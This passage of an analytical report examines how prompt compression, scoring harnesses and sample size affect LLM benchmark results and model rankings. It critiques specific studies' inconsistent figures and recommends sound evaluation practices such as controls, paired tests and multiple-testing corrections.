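The evidence for OLMo 2 is more direct because anyone can search its training data. Anand took a 15-word passage from the middle of each sufficiently long MATH-500 problem and found 183 of the 346 passages in the data. Yet Yan and colleagues saw no sign of memorisation in that model. A benchmark's problems can therefore be in the training data without the model being able to complete them.

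### A 75% pass rate without a task

Johnson's truncation study uses the same kind of cut, so its surviving scores might also come from memorization. With 30% of the prompt (r = 0.3), GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of GSM8K problems, which is 86% of its full-prompt score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept only 57% of its MATH-500 score, even with 40% of the text. For memorization to explain both results, GPT-4o-mini would have to have memorized GSM8K more thoroughly than Qwen2.5-Math-7B memorized MATH-500. This is at least possible, because each GSM8K problem has a distinctive opening that could be enough for a model to recall the rest.

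A model that had memorised all of MBPP still wouldn't know which problem to solve at r = 0.3, because truncation removes the task from nearly every prompt. Each prompt begins with the same 13 words of general instructions, ending in "Task:", so it would need at least 47 words for even the first word of the task to survive. Johnson gives the average length as 30.1 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 1. Nearly all the prompts therefore shrink to the same eight or nine words, a request to write a Python function to solve "this task".

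At temperature 0, the same prompt should give the same answer nearly every time. One function can pass the tests for only one problem, or perhaps a few very similar ones. The function would also need the right name, which isn't in the prompt. The pass rate for 50 problems should therefore be close to zero, but Johnson reports these rates.

| Model | Full MBPP prompt | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
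| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 78% | 75% |
| Mistral-Large | 62% | 38% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 56% | 8% | 2% |

DeepSeek's 2% at r = 0.3 is one problem in 50, which is conceivable, but the procedure described cannot produce GPT-4o-mini's 75% or Mistral-Large's 30%. The rates at r = 0.5 have almost the same problem, because a 30-word prompt would keep 15 words, including only the first two words of the task. Many MBPP tasks open with "Write a", so those two words rarely identify the task.

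Small differences between repeated calls don't solve the problem, because even if every call had produced a different function, the model would still have had to guess both the task and the function name that its tests use. Commercial models can vary slightly at temperature 0, and these did. If the three attempts at each problem had all passed or all failed, every pass rate based on 50 problems would be an even percentage, but 12 of the 36 rates in the study are odd, including eight of GPT-4o-mini's.

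GPT-4o-mini's apparent robustness on MBPP therefore can't be used as evidence about compression. The answer lengths Johnson reports come from the same calls, so they are also in doubt until someone can check them against the original prompts and answers.

### The two studies from March 2026

Johnson's earlier energy study, which reported the 38-fold increase in DeepSeek's answers, gives very different pass rates. It tests GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five benchmarks, including all three from the truncation study, and uses the same retention ratios. The table compares its pooled pass rates with the lowest and highest rates across the three benchmarks in the truncation study.

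| r | Energy study, pooled | Truncation study, GPT-4o-mini | Truncation study, DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 26.0% | 80–87% | 56–72% |
| 0.7 | 1.5% | 77–85% | 32–52% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 72–81% | 8–42% |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 69–75% | 2–19% |

The other benchmarks and the third model can't account for the gap. Suppose GPT-4o-mini supplied only a third of the energy study's trials, passed at the rates in the truncation study, and failed every question on the two additional benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Suppose too that the other two models failed everything. With the energy study's 500 problems from MBPP, 164 from HumanEval, 200 from GSM8K and 300 from the other two, the pooled pass rate at r = 0.7 would still be

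(500 × 0.82 + 164 × 0.85 + 200 × 0.77) / (3 × 1,164) = 20%.

The reported rate is 1.5%. The studies disagree about full prompts too. If GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek had matched their truncation-study scores and Claude had failed every problem, the pooled rate would have been 36% instead of 26%.

They also differ on how the two models compare. Over all four retention ratios, the pass rates in the energy study are nearly identical, at 7.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 6.9% for DeepSeek. In the truncation study, the simple averages are 79% and 36%, respectively.

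The energy study's figures are not a safe replacement. Its 200 MMLU questions have four choices each, so random guessing should get about 50 right. If the pooled figures cover all five benchmarks and weight every problem equally, those 50 correct answers alone would give a pass rate of about 4%, well above the 1.5% reported at r = 0.7.

*TAAC Cross Provider Safety Analysis of Prompt Compression in LLM Inference*, a Manifund funding page for Johnson's research programme, reports different results again, with nearly perfect success at r = 0.5 to 0.6 and a 42% failure rate at r = 0.3. These may come from a different experiment. The page also gives the programme's total as "4,800+" trials, although the truncation study alone reports 5,400 calls and the energy study more than 28,000.

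The public repository, as the two papers describe it, doesn't resolve the conflict. According to the truncation study, it holds energy measurements from rented hardware and the code to analyse them. The paper doesn't say that it includes the prompts, answers or test results behind the pass rates. The energy study says the repository contains all of its own benchmark data, but that would cover only one side of the disagreement. On the Manifund page, Johnson asks for $8,000 to release the evaluation software and the datasets for all seven papers in the programme, which suggests that at least some of the data were not yet public.

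The disputed tests would be cheap to rerun. *Compression Energy Paradox* (Hybos, 2026), a note on GitHub, describes a small replication of the energy study that takes an afternoon and costs about €15 in fees. Checking the MBPP result would only require sending GPT-4o-mini the truncated prompts for the same 50 problems and publishing its outputs.

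## Does the choice of benchmark change which model looks best?

The choice of benchmark sometimes changes which model looks best, but many of the reversals in compression studies come from the scoring or from chance. The order of the models can change when researchers switch benchmarks, shorten one benchmark's prompts, or run the same problems through a different test harness. Closely matched models can also swap places because of which problems happened to be in the test.

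### Last on GSM8K, first on BoolQ

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most erratic results in the study by Adeyemi and colleagues. With complete questions and the neutral system prompt, it came last of eight models on GSM8K. On BoolQ, the yes-or-no test, it beat at least six of the other seven. The table ranks it against those six, first with the neutral prompt and then with the step-by-step prompt.

| Model | GSM8K, neutral | BoolQ, neutral | GSM8K, step-by-step | BoolQ, step-by-step |
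|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7th (22.4%) | 1st (82.9%) | 2nd (95.1%) | 3rd (85.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5th (36.2%) | 2nd (82.6%) | 1st (97.1%) | 1st (89.7%) |
| GPT-4o | 1st (89.8%) | 3rd (81.5%) | 3rd (91.5%) | 2nd (87.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2nd (77.4%) | 4th (77.4%) | 4th (82.4%) | 5th (79.4%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 3rd (65.1%) | 5th (71.2%) | 5th (74.0%) | 4th (82.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4th (41.9%) | 7th (30.0%) | 6th (51.3%) | 6th (63.4%) |
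| Qwen3.5-9B | 6th (31.1%) | 6th (50.0%) | 7th (21.5%) | 7th (62.0%) |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The rank correlation between the models' orderings on GSM8K and BoolQ is −0.18 with the neutral prompt and 0.93 with the step-by-step prompt. So the two orderings were nearly unrelated with the neutral prompt and nearly the same with the step-by-step prompt.

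Most of the apparent difference between the benchmarks therefore comes from scoring. The marking program probably missed most of the Claude models' correct answers on GSM8K, whereas a "yes" or "no" is easier to find in a long reply. With the step-by-step prompt, the four commercial models ranked highest on all five benchmarks in the study, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-4-E4B in the middle, DeepSeek's model seventh and Qwen3.5-9B last.

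Some models really are better at one kind of task than another. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164, while Astra's maths score of 170 is a record. Someone choosing a model to write software could reasonably pick Fable 5.1 despite its lower overall score.

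### When the questions get shorter

Shortening the questions also changed the models' ranking on GSM8K. The next table ranks the eight models at three levels of the word filter, from L1 (function words removed) to L3 (only nouns and numbers left). The last column ranks them on complete questions with the step-by-step prompt.

| Model | Full question | L1 | L2 | L3 | Full question, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
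| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Haiku rose from last to third as the questions lost more words, even though its score fell from 22.4% to 6.8%, because the other models started with higher scores and had more points to lose. At L2, GPT-4o lost 68 points and Sonnet lost 11, partly because the program was already missing some of Sonnet's correct answers, so losing those answers could not lower its score.

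The model ranking on the heavily damaged questions was much closer to the step-by-step ranking (last column) than the ranking on the full questions was. The rank correlation with the step-by-step ranking is 0.19 for full questions, 0.55 at L1 and 0.95 at L2. This shows how badly the scoring distorted the ranking on the full questions, not that the damaged questions are a better test.

On BoolQ, where the program could read most of the stronger models' answers, shortening the questions hardly changed the models' ranking. Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-4o were the top three of the same seven models at full length, L1 and L2. Below them, only models ranked next to each other swapped places.

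### How large a gap could be chance?

A benchmark is a sample of the problems its creators could have written, and another sample would give slightly different scores. If two models have pass rates p₁ and p₂ on n problems each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

When both models pass about 65% of the time, the margin is 19 points with 50 problems, 10 with HumanEval's 164, 6 with 500, and just under 4 with GSM8K's 1,319. The formula assumes the models answered separate samples of problems. They usually answer the same problems, so a paired test can detect smaller differences.

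In Johnson's truncation study, whether DeepSeek-Chat or Mistral-Large scores higher seems to depend on both the benchmark and how much of the prompt is kept. With full prompts, Mistral led by 62% to 56% on MBPP and by 68% to 65% on HumanEval, but DeepSeek led by 72% to 64% on GSM8K. With 30% of the text removed from the GSM8K prompts, Mistral led there too, by 56% to 45%.

These results are not good evidence that the two models swap places. Each rate comes from 50 problems, so DeepSeek's 8-point lead on GSM8K amounts to four problems. That lead has a margin of error of 18 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from a 10-point lead for Mistral to a 26-point lead for DeepSeek. Mistral's later 11-point lead has a margin of about 19 points. Even the total change, 19 points in Mistral's favour, is smaller than its margin of 27.

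The confidence interval for an observed 8-point gap would exclude zero only with about 260 or more problems per model. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size would require about 530 problems per model.

We should expect equally good models to swap places between benchmarks. If two models have the same ability and we ignore ties, each benchmark is like a coin toss that decides which one comes first. With three benchmarks, there is a 75% chance that the same model won't come first on all of them.

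The same calculation applies to the top of Adeyemi and colleagues' ranking. With complete questions and the step-by-step prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, and GPT-5.4 came first on BoolQ, ARC-Easy and MMLU-STEM. But Sonnet's lead on GSM8K was about three problems out of 1,319, and its 2.4-point lead on CommonsenseQA was slightly smaller than the margin of error. GPT-5.4 led by less than half a point on both BoolQ and ARC-Easy.

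These five benchmarks give no good reason to prefer either GPT-5.4 or Sonnet over the other. Only the gap on MMLU-STEM looks decisive, with GPT-5.4 at 93.0% and Sonnet at 80.4%, but the scoring program could read just 85.4% of Sonnet's answers on that test. When both models had to answer without function words, Sonnet's score rose to 92.7%, close to GPT-5.4's 93.2%.

### A ratio that penalises good scores

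Adeyemi and colleagues also ranked the models by robustness and concluded that neither size nor accuracy without compression predicts it. GPT-5.4, the most accurate commercial model on full prompts, ranked as the least robust of the four. Its ratio of accuracy with terse answers to accuracy with L1 questions was 1.59, compared with 3.70 for Gemma-4-E4B.

The ratio compares a model's scores under two kinds of compression, so it doesn't show how well the model copes with either. GPT-5.4 averaged 92% when it answered tersely and about 58% when the questions lost their function words, while Gemma averaged about 83% and 22%. GPT-5.4 did better under both kinds of compression, but the ratio made Gemma look more robust because Gemma did so badly with shortened questions. Even a perfect score for terse answers would have given GPT-5.4 a ratio of only about 1.7.

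A more natural measure is the share of its uncompressed score that a model keeps. With terse answers, GPT-5.4 kept 99% of its average. With L1 questions on BoolQ, Haiku and Sonnet kept 93% of their scores, GPT-4o 91%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 79% and Gemma 78%. Those five models had the highest scores on the complete questions, in almost exactly that order. The other two kept less than half. Their scores with shortened questions were far below the 50% expected from guessing, so unreadable or unfinished answers probably explain much of their loss.

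On BoolQ, at least, models that are more accurate on complete questions also seem more robust to shorter ones. Even so, Adeyemi and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing models under the kind and amount of compression that the user plans to apply.

### The Compression Robustness Index

Johnson proposes another summary score, the Compression Robustness Index, or CRI. For each benchmark, it multiplies the share of the pass rate that survives compression by a penalty for longer answers:

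(Q_r / Q₀) × [1 − max(0, T_r − T₀) / T_max].

Q₀ and Q_r are the pass rates with the full and the shortened prompt, T₀ and T_r are the corresponding mean answer lengths, and T_max is the output cap of 1,024 tokens. The index is the average over the three benchmarks. A model whose pass rate did not fall and whose answers did not get longer would score 1.

DeepSeek's GSM8K results at r = 0.3 illustrate the calculation. The pass rate fell from 72% to 19%, a ratio of 0.264. The average answer grew by 624.5 tokens, or 61% of the cap, which gives a penalty factor of 0.390. Multiplying the ratio by the penalty factor gives 0.103. The table shows the same calculation for all three models.

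| Model | MBPP | HumanEval | GSM8K | CRI (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.868 | 0.846 | 0.831 | 0.848 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.421 | 0.504 | 0.345 | 0.424 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.001 | 0.166 | 0.103 | 0.090 |

The averages match Johnson's published values, but DeepSeek's average of 0.090 doesn't represent its results on any of the benchmarks. It kept almost none of its score on MBPP, while its robustness on HumanEval was more than 200 times as high. Johnson writes that GPT-4o-mini is nearly ten times as robust as DeepSeek, but the ratio is about 5 on HumanEval, 8 on GSM8K and more than 1,100 on MBPP, where DeepSeek's score depends on a single solved problem.

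The index also doesn't show why a score is low. DeepSeek kept a larger share of its pass rate on GSM8K than on HumanEval (26% against 18%), but its index is lower on GSM8K because its answers grew more there. Someone who needs correct answers and someone who pays the bill would want to see the change in pass rate and the change in answer length separately. Raising the cap can also improve the index. Mistral's HumanEval value would rise from 0.504 to 0.556 if the cap were 4,096 tokens and its answers stayed the same length.

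A model with a higher CRI isn't necessarily the better model, either. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 20% to 18% and another's from 90% to 72%, and neither model's outputs get longer. Their CRIs are 0.90 and 0.80, although the second model still solves four times as many problems.

All three benchmarks rank the models in the same order, so the choice of benchmark doesn't change which model looks best in these results. Johnson introduces the index to show that a single benchmark can mislead, and it can indeed mislead about the size of the damage.

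The inputs are doubtful because Johnson's truncation procedure could not have produced GPT-4o-mini's 75% pass rate on MBPP, and the other values come from the same runs. The published interval for DeepSeek, 0.062 to 0.116, is also too narrow. With 50 problems per benchmark, sampling error in the shortened-prompt pass rates alone would make it roughly 0.044 to 0.136. Treating all 150 calls as separate problems would give about the published interval.

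### Rankings outside compression studies

Research on ordinary prompts gives mixed evidence about how stable rankings are. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* kept the HumanEval problems and added stricter tests. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, then overtook ChatGPT, which had led both on the original tests. The ranking changed for the same code because the original tests had missed more of ChatGPT's errors.

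Besides the concise and verbose wordings, Xia and colleagues changed the HumanEval problems themselves to make them harder, more creative or otherwise different. Scores fell by 39.4% on average, but the fall ranged from 19.6% to 47.7% depending on the model, and the rankings changed considerably. For example, a model that scored 80% and had the largest fall would end up at about 42%, below a model that started at 75% and had the smallest fall, which would end up at about 60%. Overfitting to HumanEval would make a model's score fall further, though some models may just be worse at harder problems.

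Rewording a benchmark's instructions can change which model looks best. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many paraphrases of each instruction, and found that both the scores and the order of the models depended on the paraphrase. They recommend testing with several prompts instead of one. Johnson wrongly cites the paper as a general survey of robustness.

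Two studies from 2025 found more stable rankings. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues paraphrased the questions in six benchmarks and tested 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the order of the models changed relatively little. Hua and colleagues compared 12 versions of the instructions and found that rankings agreed better across versions when answers were judged by a model than when they were scored with rigid rules. Some of the instability in earlier work may therefore come from how the answers were scored, as it did for Haiku on GSM8K.

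These findings conflict less than they seem to. A ranking of 34 models usually includes strong and weak ones, and a paraphrase won't move a weak model above a strong one. The overall order can therefore stay almost the same even when the order of the top models changes. In Adeyemi and colleagues' step-by-step runs, the rank correlation between GSM8K and BoolQ across all eight models is 0.93, yet a different model scores highest on each benchmark. A high correlation is therefore little help in choosing between the top two models.

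### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a harness can change which model scores highest, even among the strongest models. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games, and a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes two set-ups.

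The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but not its hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter instead uses features the model's developer built for long tasks. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it grows too long.

OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is truncation from the beginning of the history instead of the end. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%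 to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

*The Decoder* reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI used its own set-up to claim a lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Opus had just taken first place with 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Sol's 38.3% is not directly comparable with that score, because OpenAI ran Sol outside the official test environment and on the public games, which seem to be easier. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in the official results.

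The difference grew with GPT-6 Astra in September. With the adapter, its score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% however much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With the standard harness, it ranged from 17.5% at "low" to 62.7% at "max". Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its score at "low", perhaps because a model that can't reason in hidden text writes more of its plan in the notes, which the harness keeps.

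By November, which model came first depended on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with a provider adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The last column below comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

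| Model | Standard harness | Score on the results page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100.00% |

Claude Fable 5.2 beats both Astra models with the standard harness and trails both on the results page. Its 97.72% on that page presumably comes from an adapted set-up, since the figure is far above the model's standard score. The page puts all these figures in one column, so a reader could conclude that OpenAI's models went from 8% to almost 100% in two months. With the same harness, the rise was from 8% to 63%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for using the 99.9% score to announce that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. Its headline goes too far, because the score depends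 on both the model and the harness, and the same adapter would not have produced it with a weak model.

The standard and adapted scores measure different things. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare models from different companies, and argues that a future AGI should succeed without special help. OpenAI wants the test to match how people use its models in practice. Both aims are reasonable, but an identical interface can still favor some models, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. The adapted score is probably more useful to someone buying a model, as long as every competitor is also tested with its best set-up. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores.

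The margin-of-error formula for pass rates doesn't apply to these scores, because they measure how efficiently a model plays as well as whether it finishes. Fable's 9-point lead with the standard harness could therefore be either more or less certain than a gap of the same size on GSM8K.

### Does the test measure the right ability?

A benchmark can rank models precisely and repeatably but still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. One check is whether the score changes with something that should be irrelevant. Haiku's GSM8K score fails this check, because whether the prompt asked for an "Answer:" line changed the score far more than it could have changed Haiku's school maths ability. Another check is whether different tests of the same ability agree.

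Claude Opus 5's success on ARC-AGI-3 illustrates the second check. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a model explores, learns rules, sets goals and plans. *The Decoder*'s article *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the result with Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It easily solved a puzzle with common mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

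Ning says this pattern fits training on similar games, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. If such training is the cause, part of the ARC-AGI-3 gain reflects practice with a type of puzzle rather than a general ability to learn new puzzles. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Two games are too few to determine whether the gain reflects practice or broader reasoning.

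A high score on puzzles or exams also doesn't show that a model can do a job. ARC Prize says its own games have fixed rules and clear goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. The index could still rank the models correctly for this work, but leading it doesn't mean a model is good enough to do the work.

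Compression changes what a benchmark measures. A complete GSM8K question tests whether a model can work out the arithmetic. Once a part-of-speech filter has reduced it to nouns, verbs and numbers, the question mainly tests whether the model can guess how the numbers were related. A company whose users send hurried or garbled messages might value that skill, but it would learn more by testing models on real messages from those users, because people don't drop the same words as the filter.

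## How can a comparison be made harder to mislead?

A comparison of full and shortened prompts is hardest to misread when only the prompt changes, every condition uses the same problems, and a control measures the model's score with no question. Reading a few dozen prompts and answers before the main run would have revealed several of the faults described so far.

Official guidance on testing models is new. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The publication doesn't discuss compression,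 but most of its advice applies.

### Write down what would count as failure

The plan should name the ratios, the tests and the smallest loss that matters before anyone collects data. The International Network calls this preregistration and considers it best practice. The plan should also be specific enough that some result could contradict the hypothesis. Preregistration would have helped with the MBPP sweep, where Johnson counted a steady decline as confirmation of a threshold. If the plan had predicted that the pass rate at r = 0.7 would stay within 3 points of the full-prompt rate, the prediction would have failed, because the rate fell by 12 points.

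### Choose the benchmarks and protect what must survive

In Johnson's prompts, the essential text comes at the start for HumanEval, in the middle for MBPP and throughout for GSM8K, so using all three shows whether a result holds for different kinds of prompt. But the benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty, so the effect of position needs the separate test suggested earlier, which keeps the words and changes their order. If truncation does equal damage whether the task comes first or last, position isn't the cause. Newly written problems guard against memorisation.

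The next step is to mark the text that the compressor must leave alone, such as function signatures, the labels on answer choices and instructions about the answer format. A short program can check that every compressed prompt still contains this text. If NameErrors jump or multiple-choice answers stop including a letter, the compressor has probably removed some of it.

Protecting text from compression changes the retention ratio, r, so readers need r for both the compressible text and the whole prompt. Suppose a 100-token prompt has 40 protected tokens and the compressor halves the other 60. That leaves 70 tokens, so r is 0.5 for the compressible text and 0.7 for the whole prompt.

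### Compare methods at the same measured length

Truncation, pruning and random deletion should leave the same number of tokens when they are compared. If a pruner then scores no higher than random deletion, its choice of words has no value on that benchmark. The tokens should be counted after compression, because a compressor can miss the requested ratio. Kummer and colleagues found that LLMLingua missed its target by less than 0.05 on 100-token prompts but by more than 0.15 on prompts over 8,000 tokens, so a long prompt "cut to half" might keep 65% of its text. LLMLingua-2 stayed close to its target. In the study by Adeyemi and colleagues, if the word filter deletes every word, the software restores the original question, which would then count as heavily compressed.

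An evaluator can avoid both problems by running the pruner first and counting the tokens it leaves in each problem. The evaluator can then truncate one copy of the same problem to that length and delete random words from another copy until it reaches the same length. Matching only the average length isn't safe, because one method may shorten every prompt by half while another empties some and leaves others whole. Random deletion needs several draws per problem, since a single draw may happen to keep the one number needed for the answer.

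### Include runs whose result is already known

One control removes the question and keeps everything else, including the instructions, function names and answer choices. Its score is the baseline for measuring how much of the question's benefit survives compression. On GSM8K, this score should be close to zero. A high score suggests a software fault, perhaps one that sends the full prompt by mistake.

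Another control is to send the full prompts twice and treat the second run as if it were compressed. The analysis should find no difference between the runs. If it finds one, something other than the prompt changed, such as the model version or the scoring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model.

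### Keep the harness fixed and log every answer

The International Network recommends identical scoring for every model but allows different prompts if the aim is to get each model's best performance. In a compression sweep, researchers can tune the system prompt for each model beforehand, but must then keep it the same at every length. Any instruction to be brief should go in the system prompt, where the compressor can't delete it.

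The problems used for tuning should be separate from those used for the final test. The International Network suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final test as a starting point, but says the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage. On HumanEval, that share would leave only 33 to 49 problems for the final test, so it would be better to tune on problems from another source.

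The output cap should be high enough that almost no answer reaches it, and it must not shrink with the prompt. If more answers hit the cap as prompts get shorter, all conditions need another run with a higher cap. Rerunning only the capped answers would give some conditions more room than others. It also helps to send the full and shortened versions of each problem close together in time, in random order, so that any change at the provider affects both.

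For each call, the log should include the exact prompt, the raw response, its length, whether it hit the length cap, whether the scoring program could extract an answer, and the verdict. It should also include the model version, provider, settings and code version. Researchers can use these records to calculate how much of a score drop failed extraction could explain at most. If the program extracts an answer from 98% of responses to full prompts and 90% of responses to shortened ones, correct answers it failed to extract could explain up to 10 points of the drop.

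### Read a sample before the main run

A trial with about 20 problems per benchmark is enough to catch major faults. Someone who hasn't seen the model's results should read the compressed prompts and try to solve them.

A clean sample is only partly reassuring. If 14% of the prompts had a fault, a random sample of 20 would miss it about one time in 20. A sample of 60 would miss a fault in 5% of the prompts about as often. The answers marked wrong also need checking for extraction failures.

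### Pair the results by problem

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question instead of by their averages. The same approach works for one model with two versions of a prompt. Questions differ in difficulty whichever version the model sees, and comparing the two scores on each question removes that source of noise.

Here is an invented example with 164 problems, the size of HumanEval.

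| | Passes with shortened prompt | Fails with shortened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with full prompt | 104 | 24 |
| Fails with full prompt | 10 | 26 |

The model solves 128 problems (78.0%) with the full prompt and 114 (69.5%) with the shortened one, a loss of 8.5 points. The 104 problems it always solves and the 26 it never solves say nothing about which prompt is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 34 problems whose result changed. If compression made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 is

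p = 2 × [C(34, 0) + C(34, 1) + … + C(34, 10)] / 2³⁴ = 0.024.

The p-value is below the usual 0.05 limit, so the loss is statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 15.4 points. If we treated the two runs as separate samples of problems, the interval would run from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 18.0, and we would not detect the loss.

McNemar's test requires the number of problems lost and the number gained, which can't be worked out from the pass rates alone. A model that lost 37 problems and gained 23 would have the same two pass rates, but p would be about 0.09. Researchers therefore need to publish both counts. Johnson used Welch's t-test in the truncation study, which ignores the pairing. Adeyemi and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for it and is nearly equivalent to McNemar's test for pass-or-fail results.

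Miller also gives a formula for planning the number of problems. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ at the 5% level, it reduces to

n ≈ 7.85 × V / δ²,

where V is the variance of the change in score from problem to problem. For pass-or-fail results, V is slightly less than the share of problems whose result changes. If V is 0.2, detecting a 5-point loss takes about 630 problems. GSM8K has enough, but HumanEval's 164 can reliably detect only losses of about 10 points.

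### Repeated runs are not new problems

Suppose the researchers in the invented example run everything three times at temperature 0 and get identical answers each time. Pooling the runs gives 72 losses and 30 gains, and p falls below 0.0001. But they have learned nothing new about compression, because they still have only 34 problems whose result changed.

Answers can vary a little even at temperature 0, partly because providers process requests in batches, as the International Network notes. Averaging the scores of repeated answers to each problem, then comparing those averages, handles this variation correctly. When a compression method deletes words at random, scores from different random deletions need to be averaged in the same way. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparisons that are paired by question and include repeated answers.

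At higher temperatures, repeats help. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats would help less and less, because they can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more between questions. A sweep meant to guide real use should therefore run at the temperature people will use.

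Such mistakes are common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the true margin of error is twice the published one.

### Allow for the number of tests

A sweep of three models, three benchmarks, three methods and three ratios involves 81 comparisons with the full prompt. If compression had no effect, we would still expect about four of them to have p below 0.05.

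Two standard corrections start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, accepting results until a p-value exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/m, finds the largest k that passes, and accepts every result up to that point. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results.

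If four p-values are 0.001, 0.024, 0.030 and 0.20, only the first is significant under Holm's method, because 0.024 is above 0.05/3. The first three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm's method suits a few main claims, while Benjamini–Hochberg is better for a broad search whose results later experiments will check.

Adeyemi and colleagues ran 320 tests, and all 278 significant results survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them. But a correction for multiple testing can't separate the effect of a shorter question from the effect of the lower output cap that came with it.

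### Test the difference between benchmarks directly

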